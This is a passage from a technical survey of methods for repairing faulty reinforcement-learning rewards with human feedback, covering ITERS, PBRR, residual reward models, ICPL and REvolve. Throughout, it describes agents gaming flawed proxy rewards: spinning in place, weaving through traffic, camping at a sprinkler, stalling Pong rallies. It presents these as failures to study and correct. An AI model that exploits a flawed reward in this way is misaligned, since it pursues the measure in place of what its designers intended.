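Multiplying the whole proxy reward by ten doesn't change its best policy, but it multiplies the right side of the condition by ten, so $\lambda$ has to grow to match. A designer therefore can't infer much about the weight a new task needs from the weight that worked in an earlier one.

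The wanted policy must also earn more than behaviour that nobody has marked yet. An agent can avoid the penalty for four turns in a row by turning three times, moving forward, and repeating. It needs no memory for this if it circles a square of four cells, because its position and orientation determine when to move forward. Over 100 time steps it moves forward 25 times and earns −25, which is worse than walking to the goal. But if the goal were 30 steps away, walking there would earn −29, and no value of $\lambda$ would make walking the best policy. A strong penalty would only make the agent switch from spinning to circling, until the user marked the circling too. This is a good reason to give feedback in several rounds.

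### False alarms

If the network wrongly predicts marks for good behaviour, it raises $M(\pi_w)$ and so shrinks the difference on the left side. In the invented driving example, the weaving car gained 1 point from its burst of three lane changes, and after one objection it collects 3 predicted marks over its five-step windows. A car that overtakes calmly, with one change out and one change back much later, collects none if the network is perfect. In that case, $\lambda$ must exceed 1/3.

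Suppose the network also predicts a quarter of a mark for any window with only one or two lane changes. Each of the calm car's changes falls inside five windows, which gives it 2.5 marks in total. The weaving car gets 4 marks, three from its bad windows and one from four windows with only one or two changes. The difference drops to 1.5, so $\lambda$ has to be twice as large to have the same effect. If the false prediction rises to half a mark, both cars get 5 marks and the added term can't distinguish them at any $\lambda$. Above half a mark, a larger $\lambda$ favours weaving.

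A false alarm at every step has a different effect, because its total depends on how long a run lasts. If all runs have the same length, as in the 14-day inventory task, it lowers every return equally and doesn't change what the agent learns. In the grid world, where reaching the goal ends the run, it even helps. A network that predicts $m$ marks for every four-step window, including those where the agent walks, would penalize the spinner for 97 windows and the walker for five. The threshold for $\lambda m$ would be 7/92, or about 0.076, only slightly higher than with a perfect network.

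So the grid world can't show that the network in ITERS learned to recognise spinning. The training data add to the doubt, because the only unmarked examples come from an agent that does nothing but turn. The first mark for four turns would therefore raise the count of nearly every stored stretch. The network would then have almost no unmarked examples to learn from and might predict marks for everything. This would fit the explanation Gajcin and colleagues suspect for the slow learning at the highest weight.

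The same fault could be disastrous on a highway, where a run also ends when the car crashes. If false alarms subtract 1.6 points per step in the invented example, the full forty-step drive scores 40 − 64 = −24, while crashing on the first step scores −20 − 1.6 = −21.6, so the car would do better to crash at once. Bonuses can instead lead the agent to prolong a run. In a task that subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal, a constant bonus of more than 1 point per step makes it better for the agent never to reach the goal.

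$\lambda$ has an upper limit even without false alarms, because a marked manoeuvre is occasionally the right one. Suppose three quick lane changes near the end of a drive are the only way to avoid a collision. The lane changes lose $3\lambda m$ points and the crash loses 20, so crashing gives the higher return once $\lambda m$ exceeds about 6.7, which happens at the fourth mark when $\lambda=2$.

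### Penalties that depend on the past

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). The ITERS penalty breaks this assumption, and the agent's lack of memory could also make training unstable. In the grid world, a turn receives a penalty of $\lambda m$ after three other turns but none when the agent has just arrived in a cell. A DQN whose inputs are only position, goal and orientation can't distinguish these situations, so its estimate for a turn reflects a penalty near the average over its recent experience. While the agent is spinning, this average is close to the full penalty, which discourages even the one turn it needs to face the goal. Once it stops spinning, the average falls and turning is discouraged less, so training may alternate between the two behaviors.

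The fix is to include the relevant history in the state. For a penalty on four turns, the last three actions are enough. With two possible actions, this gives eight versions of each state. The highway car would need its lane positions over the previous few steps, or a count of recent lane changes.

The length of the window matters for the same reason. It must be long enough to hold whatever the viewer objects to, since a two-step window can't contain three lane changes. A longer window makes the agent remember more and the network process more numbers. It also increases the penalty. Three lane changes in successive steps fall inside three five-step windows but eight ten-step windows, so a designer who doubles the window from five steps to ten without lowering $\lambda$ nearly triples the penalty for each burst.

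The reward also changes from one round of feedback to the next, while the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials. A DQN learns partly from stored experience, and rewards stored before the latest marks do not include the new penalty unless the program recalculates them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the relationship between a shaping term's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as an unresolved question.

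### Human signals added to a correct reward

A human signal doesn't have to be added to the reward. In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a trainer's signals with a task's own reward, using Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 per step until the car leaves the valley. They took two models $\hat H(s,a)$ of trainers' reactions from earlier TAMER sessions with 19 people, one of middling quality and the other the best of the 19. They kept each model fixed while an agent trained for 500 runs using SARSA, a standard algorithm for learning action values.

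One method, *reward shaping*, added the predicted reaction to the reward, multiplied by a weight that shrank by 2% after every run, so about 13% of it remained after 100 runs. *Action biasing* did not change the reward. It added the weighted prediction to the action values only when the agent chose an action, and it collected the most reward over the 500 runs with both models. *Control sharing* came second. It took the action directly from the trainer's model with a probability that started at 1 and shrank at the same rate. Reward shaping also improved on SARSA alone.

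Another of the eight methods turned the trainer's model into a potential, and it had less influence than any of the others. Knox and Stone argue that this is because trainers' reactions mostly show which action is better in a given state and carry little information about which states are better. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use that information.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the test with the four most successful methods and added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, which gives 1 point for every step the pole stays up. They compared each method with SARSA alone and with the trainer's model alone, on both total reward and performance at the end of training. The table shows the results at each method's best weight.

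| Method | How it uses the trainer's model | Mountain Car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds its prediction to the action values when choosing | Beat both comparisons on both measures | Beat both comparisons on both measures |
| Control sharing | Lets it choose the action some of the time | Beat both comparisons on both measures | Beat both comparisons on both measures |
| Q augmentation | Adds its prediction to the action values when choosing and when learning | Beat SARSA on both measures and the trainer's model at the end | Beat both comparisons, but clearly behind the first two methods |
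| Reward shaping | Adds its prediction to the reward | Beat SARSA on both measures and the trainer's model at the end | No significant change from SARSA alone |

Reward shaping also came last when they compared the methods over a range of weights instead of only at the best weight. They concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it alters the updates to the action values. Reward shaping is meant to guide exploration by changing the reward, but this change makes the agent learn the wrong values for the task.

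This ranking doesn't settle how to correct a faulty reward, because Knox and Stone scored every method by the task's own reward, which they treated as the definition of good behaviour. They let the trainer's influence fade for the same reason. If the weight in ITERS faded in the same way, the car would eventually go back to weaving. A correction is meant to change the learned values, because the values learned from the proxy make weaving attractive.

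Directly influencing which action the agent chooses can still correct its behavior if the influence is permanent. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2019) describes a method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions during training and a classifier learns to block similar ones. Blocking avoids the need to choose the size of a penalty. But it requires judging a single action, and for the weaving car only the third lane change would deserve a block.

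In 2012, Knox and Stone also let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the task's reward. They increased the influence of the trainer's model in situations similar to those with recent feedback and reduced it elsewhere, rather than fading it steadily. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed SARSA alone on the two tasks, but one of the researchers was the trainer, and three training sessions per condition were too few for the differences to reach statistical significance. ITERS applies the same $\lambda$ everywhere, regardless of how many similar situations the user has seen.

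### Advice that should leave the best policy alone

Other researchers wanted to add human advice to the reward while keeping the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but people rarely think in potentials. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) had extended potentials from states to state-action pairs, so that advice could favour a particular action. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that such advice can easily backfire. Suppose an expert tries to encourage action $a$ in state $s$ by setting $\Phi(s,a)=1$ and every other potential to 0. Without discounting, taking the action then adds $0-1=-1$ to the reward, which discourages it.

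Their solution was to let the program work out the potential. The expert writes any advice reward $R^{\dagger}(s,a)$, and the agent learns a second value function $\Phi$ for its negative. Once learning has settled, $\Phi$ satisfies, on average over the next state and action,

$$\Phi(s,a)=-R^{\dagger}(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

and rearranging gives $\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)=R^{\dagger}(s,a)$. The shaping term thus has the potential-based form and also equals the expert's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as $\Phi$ started at zero.

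One test of the method used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that rewarded every move right or down. When this advice was added directly to the reward, the agent found a cycle that kept collecting it and stopped pursuing the goal. With the learned potential, the agent reached the goal sooner than one without advice. On a pole-balancing task, the method learned faster than three other ways of shaping the reward. The advice was good in both tests, so they could not show whether bad advice would change the final policy.

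The two properties are hard to reconcile. If the added term equals the advice on average, the agent is in effect training on the task's reward plus the advice, and bad advice can change which policy maximizes that sum. Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the proof. The proof subtracts the initial potential $\Phi_0$, but $\Phi$ keeps changing while the agent learns. At time $t$ the action values are off by the current potential $\Phi_t$, so starting $\Phi$ at zero doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

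Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. A corrected version, which adds $\Phi_t$ back before choosing an action, found it. But the correction also removed the benefit of good advice, and an agent advised to move towards the goal learned more slowly than one without advice. They attribute this to timing, because with positive advice the latest potentials are more negative than those behind the earlier rewards, so adding them back pushes the agent away from the advised actions.

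Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't change the reward, much like action biasing. The agent learns one value function from the task's reward and another from the advice, and chooses actions using a weighted combination of the two. The weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps. PIES found the shortest route despite the bad adviser. With good advice, it learned faster than SARSA on the small grid and the two larger tasks.

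PIES suits someone who trusts the reward but doubts the advice. An ITERS user doubts the reward and trusts the feedback, so a correction that disappears on schedule would be useless to them. Even the intended users of PIES must decide how quickly to fade out the advice, and that depends on knowing how good it is. On the small grid, the best values Behboudian and colleagues tried were 5 runs for fading out the bad advice and 50 for the good advice. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies this fixed schedule as the method's weakness, because the agent can spend too long on bad advice and too little time on good advice.

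## Can comparisons between whole runs repair a reward with fewer judgements?

ITERS can lower the reward for a marked stretch but never raise it, and someone has to set the shaping weight by hand. Comparisons between two runs avoid both restrictions. A choice can justify a change in either direction, and many choices together imply how large the change should be. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this idea in Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which they published in October 2025 and have since revised. PBRR keeps the designer's proxy as written and adds a learned correction $g$ to every transition, meaning a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$:

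$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

This saves judgements only if the correction is easier to learn than a whole reward.

### One round of repair

Each round begins by training an agent on the current reward. The program then collects $k$ runs from this agent and $k$ runs from a *reference policy*, an existing way of doing the task that need not be good, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A judge compares each of the agent's runs with each reference run, making $k^2$ comparisons. The program then trains a correction network from scratch on all the comparisons collected so far, so later judgements can outweigh an early mistake, unlike in ITERS.

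An agent that has learned to exploit a faulty reward does much the same thing in every run, so a judge who compares only those runs has little to choose between. Runs from the reference policy give the judge different behaviour to compare them with.

To train the network, the program splits the comparisons into two sets. $D^+$ holds those where the original proxy already gave the preferred run the higher return, and $D^-$ holds those where it did not. Write $\tau_w$ for the preferred run, $\tau_l$ for the rejected one and $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over a run. With the signs written out, training minimises

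$$\mathcal L(g)=-\sum_{D}\log P(\tau_w\succ\tau_l)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\bigl[g(\tau_w)^2+g(\tau_l)^2\bigr]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_w)^2 .$$

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry fit over all comparisons $D$, with returns taken from the repaired reward. The second part keeps the correction near zero on both runs wherever the proxy ranked them correctly. The third part applies where the proxy was wrong, and it keeps the correction near zero on the preferred run only. ($\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the parts of this formula and are unrelated to the shaping weight $\lambda$ in ITERS.)

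Two invented drives show what the third part does. A weaving drive with fifteen lane changes has a proxy return of 40. The reference policy stays behind a slow lorry for a while and gets 38. The viewer prefers the reference drive, although the proxy implies only a 12% chance of that choice. Shifting the difference by 5 points in its favour would raise the chance to 95%. That shift could come from adding 5 points to the reference drive, for returns of 40 and 43, or from taking 5 from the weaving drive, for 35 and 38. Both fit the choice equally well, so the first part is the same for both. The third part adds a penalty of $25\lambda_2$ for raising the reference drive and none for lowering the weaving drive, so training lowers the weaving drive.

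The difference matters because of drives nobody has judged. Suppose a third drive overtakes the lorry calmly, with one lane change out and one back, and has a proxy return of 39. If the program takes 5 points from the weaving drive by subtracting a third of a point per lane change, the calm drive falls to about 38.3. That is the highest return of the three, so the next agent learns to overtake calmly. If the program had instead raised the reference drive to 43, the next agent would have learned to sit behind lorries.

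In this example, a penalty of more than half a point per lane change would push the calm drive below the reference drive. The formula does little to prevent this, because a wider gap always fits a consistent choice slightly better. $g$ also cannot penalise only the third lane change in five steps, as the ITERS penalty could, unless the state records earlier lanes.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give small examples of PBRR at its best and at its worst. In the first, an agent picks one of $n$ options, and the truly best option has the second-highest proxy reward. A single comparison rules out the option with the highest proxy reward, and the agent switches to the best one. Comparing random pairs would take $n/2$ comparisons on average. In the second example, the agent's new choice beats the reference but isn't the best option. The proxy had already ranked that choice above the reference, so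 the second part of the formula resists any further change and the agent never tries the best option.

To reduce this influence, the program sets both weights to 10 divided by the number of comparisons in $D^+$. As correct rankings accumulate, the weights shrink and the fit to people's choices dominates.

### Four tasks with a known fault

Three of the four test tasks, including the highway on-ramp, come from the reward-hacking benchmark by Pan and colleagues. The fourth is a small grid world from a 2017 collection of safety tests.

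| | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Traffic | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | The level of lockdown | Insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | A fleet of cars at an on-ramp | A robot on a grid |
| Fault in the proxy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of health | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | Pays for visiting a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered |
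| Behaviour it produces | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Cheap treatment that harms the patient | Cars that block the ramp | A robot that stays at the sprinkler |
| Reference policy | Imitates real government strategies | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | Waters only some of the tomatoes |
| Steps per run | 192 | 5,760 | 300 | 100 |
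| Comparisons per round | 6,241 | 1,521 | 361 | 361 |

A program answered in place of people, drawing each answer at random from the Bradley-Terry model using the returns under the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that so many answers from human experts would be prohibitively expensive. At ten seconds each, the 6,241 comparisons in one round of the pandemic task would take a person more than 17 hours. They involve only 158 different runs, though, so a person could probably save much of that time by sorting the runs instead. In the glucose task, the program cut each run into thirds to save memory, so it compared long segments rather than whole runs.

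The experiments compared PBRR with five other methods. The first learned a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and collected judgements on the pairs of runs on which its reward models disagreed most. The second, from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), added a learned correction to the proxy, as PBRR does, but omitted the second and third parts of the formula and the comparisons against a reference policy. The third and fourth were these two methods with an added penalty when the agent strayed from the reference policy. The fifth used that penalty with the unrepaired proxy and no feedback.

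### Results in simulation

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a scale on which the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1. After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every other method on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, traffic, it only matched the reward learned from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every other method on all four tasks, and it always outperformed its reference policy.

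These results averaged only three random seeds, which is very few for methods whose performance varies this much. The revised paper adds six more seeds for PBRR and the four competing methods that use feedback, mostly over fewer rounds. With nine seeds, PBRR beat each of the four by a statistically significant margin in at least one round on every task except traffic, and none of them significantly beat PBRR once feedback had begun. A significant lead in one round out of several is a fairly lenient test, but PBRR's average over the middle five seeds also matched or exceeded theirs in every round from the second onwards.

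The tomato task shows how the competing methods failed. The true reward counts each tomato only once, on the first visit. In many of the 1,800 comparisons given to the method that started from scratch, the run with more visits to tomatoes won. The method learned to reward every entry into a tomato's cell, so its agent kept returning to the same tomato. The proxy already counted each tomato only once, so repairing it didn't require learning that rule again.

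The residual reward model failed because the runs being compared were too similar. Its agent headed for the sprinkler in every run and sometimes watered a few tomatoes on the way. Comparisons between these runs trained the network to assign value to those tomatoes, so the next agent took the same route. The network never learned the value of the tomatoes elsewhere on the grid.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested the two components of PBRR separately. When they kept the comparisons with the reference policy but used only the first part of the formula, performance was lower and less stable on all four tasks. In the tomato task, the network raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy's partial route, much like the hypothetical car that learns to sit behind lorries. When they gave the full formula to the residual reward model, it still needed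 more comparisons than PBRR on every task except traffic. The formula's second and third parts overlap, since removing just one of them hurt performance only in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

The reference policy could be a randomly initialised neural network, which worked about as well as one that imitated demonstrations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to coverage, meaning that the reference has to visit different situations from the agent, while its skill hardly matters. PBRR is therefore easier to use, since nobody has to supply demonstrations, but a human judge could find it dull to watch so many aimless runs.

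The proxy matters much more. PBRR assumes that designers usually err by rewarding something too highly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead made the proxy punish visits to three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still got close to the best possible score but needed more comparisons. When they replaced the proxy with a random network, PBRR did not get close to that score, and they recommend learning from scratch in such cases.

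Slightly noisier answers had no effect on the tomato task, but doubling the noise level lowered performance. At that level, a pair that the judge had ranked correctly 90% of the time was ranked correctly only 75% of the time. Real people may well be that unreliable when they compare two long runs that differ in many ways.

Fresh agents trained on the repaired reward also did well, so the repair did not depend on one particular agent. In the glucose task, however, performance eventually declined when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair, so the reward evidently still had a flaw that longer training exposed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate, for all methods, using trial data that included runs of an agent trained on the true reward, which is a small advantage that a real user would lack.

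### What the theorems assume

The paper's first two theorems give an upper bound on the return PBRR loses while learning. The bound on total loss over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It matches an earlier method's bound up to a constant factor. The proofs assume that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have known size limits, and that judges answer according to the Bradley-Terry model.

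The bounds also require a safeguard. The program must keep a list of all policies that could still be the best, given the answers so far, and measure how much a comparison between any two of them could reveal. If comparing the current agent with the reference policy would reveal too little, the program must compare the most informative pair instead. Nobody can compute such a list for neural network rewards in tasks this large, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched the safeguard off in all four test tasks. The bounds therefore do not cover the version that produced the results above.

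The revised paper tests the version with the safeguard on three random problems with six states each, small enough for a computer to check all 729 policies. Losses grew more slowly than $\sqrt T$, as the theorem allows. For this result, the researchers had to shrink the margin of uncertainty far below the value in the proof, because at that value the program would never have ruled out any policy.

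A third theorem, for when the safeguard is off, shows that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that the judges never make mistakes and that they rank runs by how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. It also assumes that they compare every run either policy could produce, and that the repaired reward is consistent with every answer. The simulated judges made random errors and ranked runs by return, so this theorem does not strictly apply to the experiments either. Even where it holds, it guarantees very little if the reference policy is a random network.

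### The same correction on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues published their method in July 2025, a few months before PBRR, and their own results are much better than its showing as a baseline suggests. They call the starting reward $r^0$ a prior and add a learned residual $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r^0(s,a)+r'\bigl(s,a,r^0(s,a)\bigr).$$

The residual network receives the prior's value as an input, and its output always lies between −1 and 1. It could not correct a prior with much larger values, so the program scales such priors down first. Training uses only the Bradley-Terry fit. The judge compares short segments throughout training, typically making 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, while the agent keeps learning.

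Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of prior: code written by GPT-5, a reward inferred from demonstrations, and a simple formula, such as the distance from a robot's hand to an object and from the object to its target. On eight simulated tasks, six with a robot arm and two with walking robots, agents generally learned faster with each kind of prior than with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns a reward from scratch. On two of the arm tasks, agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those also trained with the correction reached 100%.

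The prior also let the method work with fewer judgements and with more errors in them. A program supplied all the judgements in these tests. When they were collected 5 at a time instead of 50, or a quarter as often, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the corrected formula and the corrected GPT-5 code stayed at 85% or higher. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the judgements wrong, the corrected formula succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 16% for a different method that learned from scratch. With 15% wrong, the figures were 46% and 2%.

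In the one test with people, five volunteers made 400 choices in total on a window-opening task, and the corrected formula led to faster learning and higher success rates than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each segment's cumulative reward with the video, so the volunteers could rely on a number that no real user would have. The test is therefore better evidence of how the method performs with few answers than of how it performs with unaided human judgement.

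Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts with their method and in none with PEBBLE. On an easier pushing task, the success rates were closer, at 95% and 90%.

The contrast with the tomato task arises mainly because the starting rewards are faulty in different ways. A formula that rewards a robot for approaching an object is incomplete, but following it brings the robot to where the useful behaviour begins, whereas the sprinkler draws the agent away from most of the tomatoes. Even so, the method can sometimes overcome a misleading prior. It still reached 100% when Cao and colleagues reversed the prior's sign, which rewarded the robot for moving away. They explain that the network can learn to treat low values of the prior as good. Frequent questions probably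 helped too, because the agent was still trying many different behaviours when the judge first saw it. In the PBRR tests, each agent had settled into a consistent behaviour before anyone compared its runs.

### When a language model rewrites the reward

A learned correction is a neural network, so nobody can read it to find out what it penalises. In other methods, a language model writes the whole reward as program code, and people's choices guide its revisions. These methods follow the approach of Eureka (Ma and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each function, and GPT-4 revises the one that worked best. The original version picks the best one with a hand-written measure of success. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that anyone who could write a good measure could probably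 have written a good reward as well.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the measure with a person's choices. The name stands for in-context preference learning, because the model learns from examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six reward functions, the program trains an agent with each, and a person watches one video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then writes six new functions using the code behind those two videos, a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and a list of differences between the winners of successive rounds.

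Yu and colleagues count the effort as 49 comparisons. In each of five rounds, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the rest takes four, which makes 45 in total. Choosing among the five winners takes another four. In practice, the person watches 30 videos and makes 11 decisions.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three methods that learn a reward network from scratch, using nine simulated robot tasks and simulated judges. Two of the tasks were so easy that every method got the maximum score. On the other seven, ICPL scored higher with 49 comparisons than the other methods did with 15,000. They conclude that ICPL reduces human effort at least thirtyfold.

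Most of that saving comes from what GPT-4 already knew. When GPT-4 wrote the same number of functions with no feedback, it still outscored the conventional methods that used 15,000 comparisons on those seven tasks. The gap between GPT-4's scores with and without the choices is a fair estimate of what the choices contribute. They raised the score from 9.4 to 12.0 for a four-legged robot called Ant, and from 9.5 to 13.2 for a robot hand. On the other tasks the gains were smaller or absent. Each score is the best of five experiments, and results varied a lot between experiments.

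Five volunteers then replaced the simulated judge on five of the tasks. Their choices led to scores of 11.1 for Ant and 10.7 for the hand, preserving only part of the improvement seen with the simulated judge. Yu and colleagues count three of the five tasks as improvements over GPT-4 alone. They left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow changing commands, because viewers could not tell from a video whether it was following them.

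The most informative test, making a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human", had no correct reward to compare with. In GPT-4's first attempts, the robot mostly lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump by any simple measure of height. The volunteer instead chose a robot that bent both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was crouching and jumping with both legs. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one that GPT-4 had produced without feedback. All 20 watched the same two videos, so the vote supports this one result but doesn't show how often the method would succeed.

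REvolve needs more work from people and searches more widely. It keeps a population of reward functions, and GPT-4 makes new ones by altering one part of a function or combining parts of two. Each of its seven generations adds 16 functions, and the program trains an agent on each. Evaluators then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, choose the better clip or declare a tie, and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The program uses their choices to calculate Elo ratings, which determine the functions that survive and the ones GPT-4 is likely to develop further.

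For the human-feedback experiments, Hazra and colleagues recruited ten people for each generation. Each person compared 20 pairs, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over a full search. The experiments covered three simulated tasks: driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand that opens a door. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka with human judgements in place of its measure of success, and ran both methods with a hand-written measure instead of human judgements. New evaluators then compared the best agent from each method.

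| | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve with a hand-written measure | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with a hand-written measure | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Reward written by experts | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of about 180 points over the experts' reward means that viewers would pick REvolve's agent roughly 74% of the time. They would pick it only 57% to 60% of the time over the agent from the REvolve version with a hand-written measure. Human feedback therefore improved the result, but by less than the language model and the search had already improved on the experts' reward. Part of the improvement from human feedback may come from the ticked boxes, because the versions with people received comments as well as choices. The whole comparison used two random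 seeds.

### Readable code or a learned term

The methods differ a good deal in what they cost, and the number of comparisons is only part of it.

| | Comparisons | Who made them | Agents trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBRR | 361 to 6,241 per round | A program | One per round |
| Residual reward models | 500 to 5,000 in the main simulated tests; 400 with people | A program; five volunteers on one task | One, during which the reward keeps changing |
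| ICPL | 49 | A program; seven volunteers across six tasks | 30 |
| REvolve | 1,400 | Ten evaluators per generation | 112 |

A full experiment by Yu and colleagues took less than a day on one graphics processor, but their volunteers waited several hours between rounds. In the driving task used by Hazra and colleagues, one generation took about 50 hours on 16 processors, so seven would take about two weeks. These methods save human judgements partly by using computing time on agents that people then reject.

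In return, the designer gets a reward that people can check before anyone trains an agent on it. For example, the code that GPT-5 wrote for a walking robot in the experiments by Cao and colleagues adds up points for speed, posture and height, whereas the task's true reward multiplies its posture and speed terms. A reader can work out that a robot standing still at the right height would collect half of the maximum reward. The code also deducts points for walking faster than the target speed, which the task allows. If the reward were a neural network, the same faults would be noticed only when an agent exploited them. A designer can also correct a line of code by hand, without collecting new comparisons.

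A readable reward can still fail in new conditions. Hazra and colleagues used the best reward code for driving to train new agents in a simulated town with heavier traffic. The cars lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 71 under the experts' reward, while a human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming vehicles, which no reward function could have fixed by itself.

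Reward functions written as code are also less closely tied to people's choices. PBRR adjusts its correction until the repaired reward best fits the comparisons, so a designer can measure how many it still ranks wrongly. A language model given a good and a bad reward function has to guess which lines made the difference, and nothing forces the next function it writes to rank the old videos correctly. The model can use only quantities that the simulator provides by name. Yu and colleagues found that results depended on how varied the first six functions were, since a person can't choose a kind of behaviour that none of the agents shows.

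A designer can combine the two approaches, as Cao and colleagues did when they froze code written by GPT-5 and trained a correction on top. On the robot arm tasks where the program could read the objects' positions, the robot learned faster and succeeded more often with this combination than with any other prior they tried. On the walking tasks, the robot learned more slowly with it than with a one-line formula that only penalised leaning over.

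## Which runs should people see, how often, and what should they be asked?

ITERS stops training every 10,000 or 20,000 steps to show someone ten runs. PBRR asks for hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round, and ICPL asks for a few choices among 30 videos. How useful a judgement is depends on the run and the point in training, so a good schedule can save people a lot of work.

### When to ask

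The least demanding schedule collects every judgement at the start and then trains without people. Christiano and colleagues tested it in 2017 as a variation on their usual design. In the usual design, the agent trained on the current reward model while one program sent pairs of the agent's clips to people and another refitted the reward model to their answers. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent. People were then asked less often, with the rate falling to half its initial value after two million time steps.

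In one experiment, a simulated judge gave all its answers at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so a rally could repeat the same sequence of shots forever.

An untrained player misses most balls, so its clips presumably show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model fitted to those clips learns little except that missing is bad. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate. If $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$, the judgements cover whatever is common under $d^{\pi_0}$, where $\pi_0$ is the early policy, but the agent soon needs accurate rewards under the $d^{\pi}$ of a later one. The same problem arises with the weaving car, because a car that can barely stay on the road isn't yet weaving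 past lorries, so viewers have no weaving to object to.

A single feedback session can be enough if the runs already include good behaviour. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, fitted reward models to ratings of stored runs, and new agents learned well from those models. But the runs came from an agent trained on the true reward, and a designer with a faulty reward has no such agent.

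In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits less well with the Pong failure. They gathered all 2,000 ratings early in training, and their agents still outscored agents trained on the true reward in all six simulated tasks. However, a program supplied the ratings, and the result holds only when the number of rating categories is chosen well for each task. Gathering all the feedback early evidently doesn't always make training fail, but a designer can't tell in advance whether it will.

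Asking people for feedback throughout training keeps their judgements close to the agent's current behaviour, but they have to be available all the time. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered at uneven rates, and a hopping robot progressed irregularly because one of them departed from the schedule. If people are asked in rounds, they can answer each round in one sitting, but between rounds the agent's behaviour drifts away from what they judged. Asking more often at the start seems sensible, and Kharyal and colleagues did this with their own method, but rival methods did worse when given the same schedule.

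### How much of a run to show

Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model learns more from clips than from single frames, and that longer clips are more informative per clip but less so per frame.

The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which the time people needed had begun to grow in proportion to the length of the clip. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so lengthening the clip added little time. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, likewise found that longer segments taught a four-legged robot more than single steps did.

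This reasoning gives the clip length that takes the least human effort when learning a reward from scratch. A clip used to look for a known kind of fault must also be long enough to contain it.

### Which runs to show

Random selection is the simplest method, and more complex methods do not always improve on it. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the judgements. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most, since judgements of those pairs should be informative. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on a four-legged robot task but not on simpler tasks.

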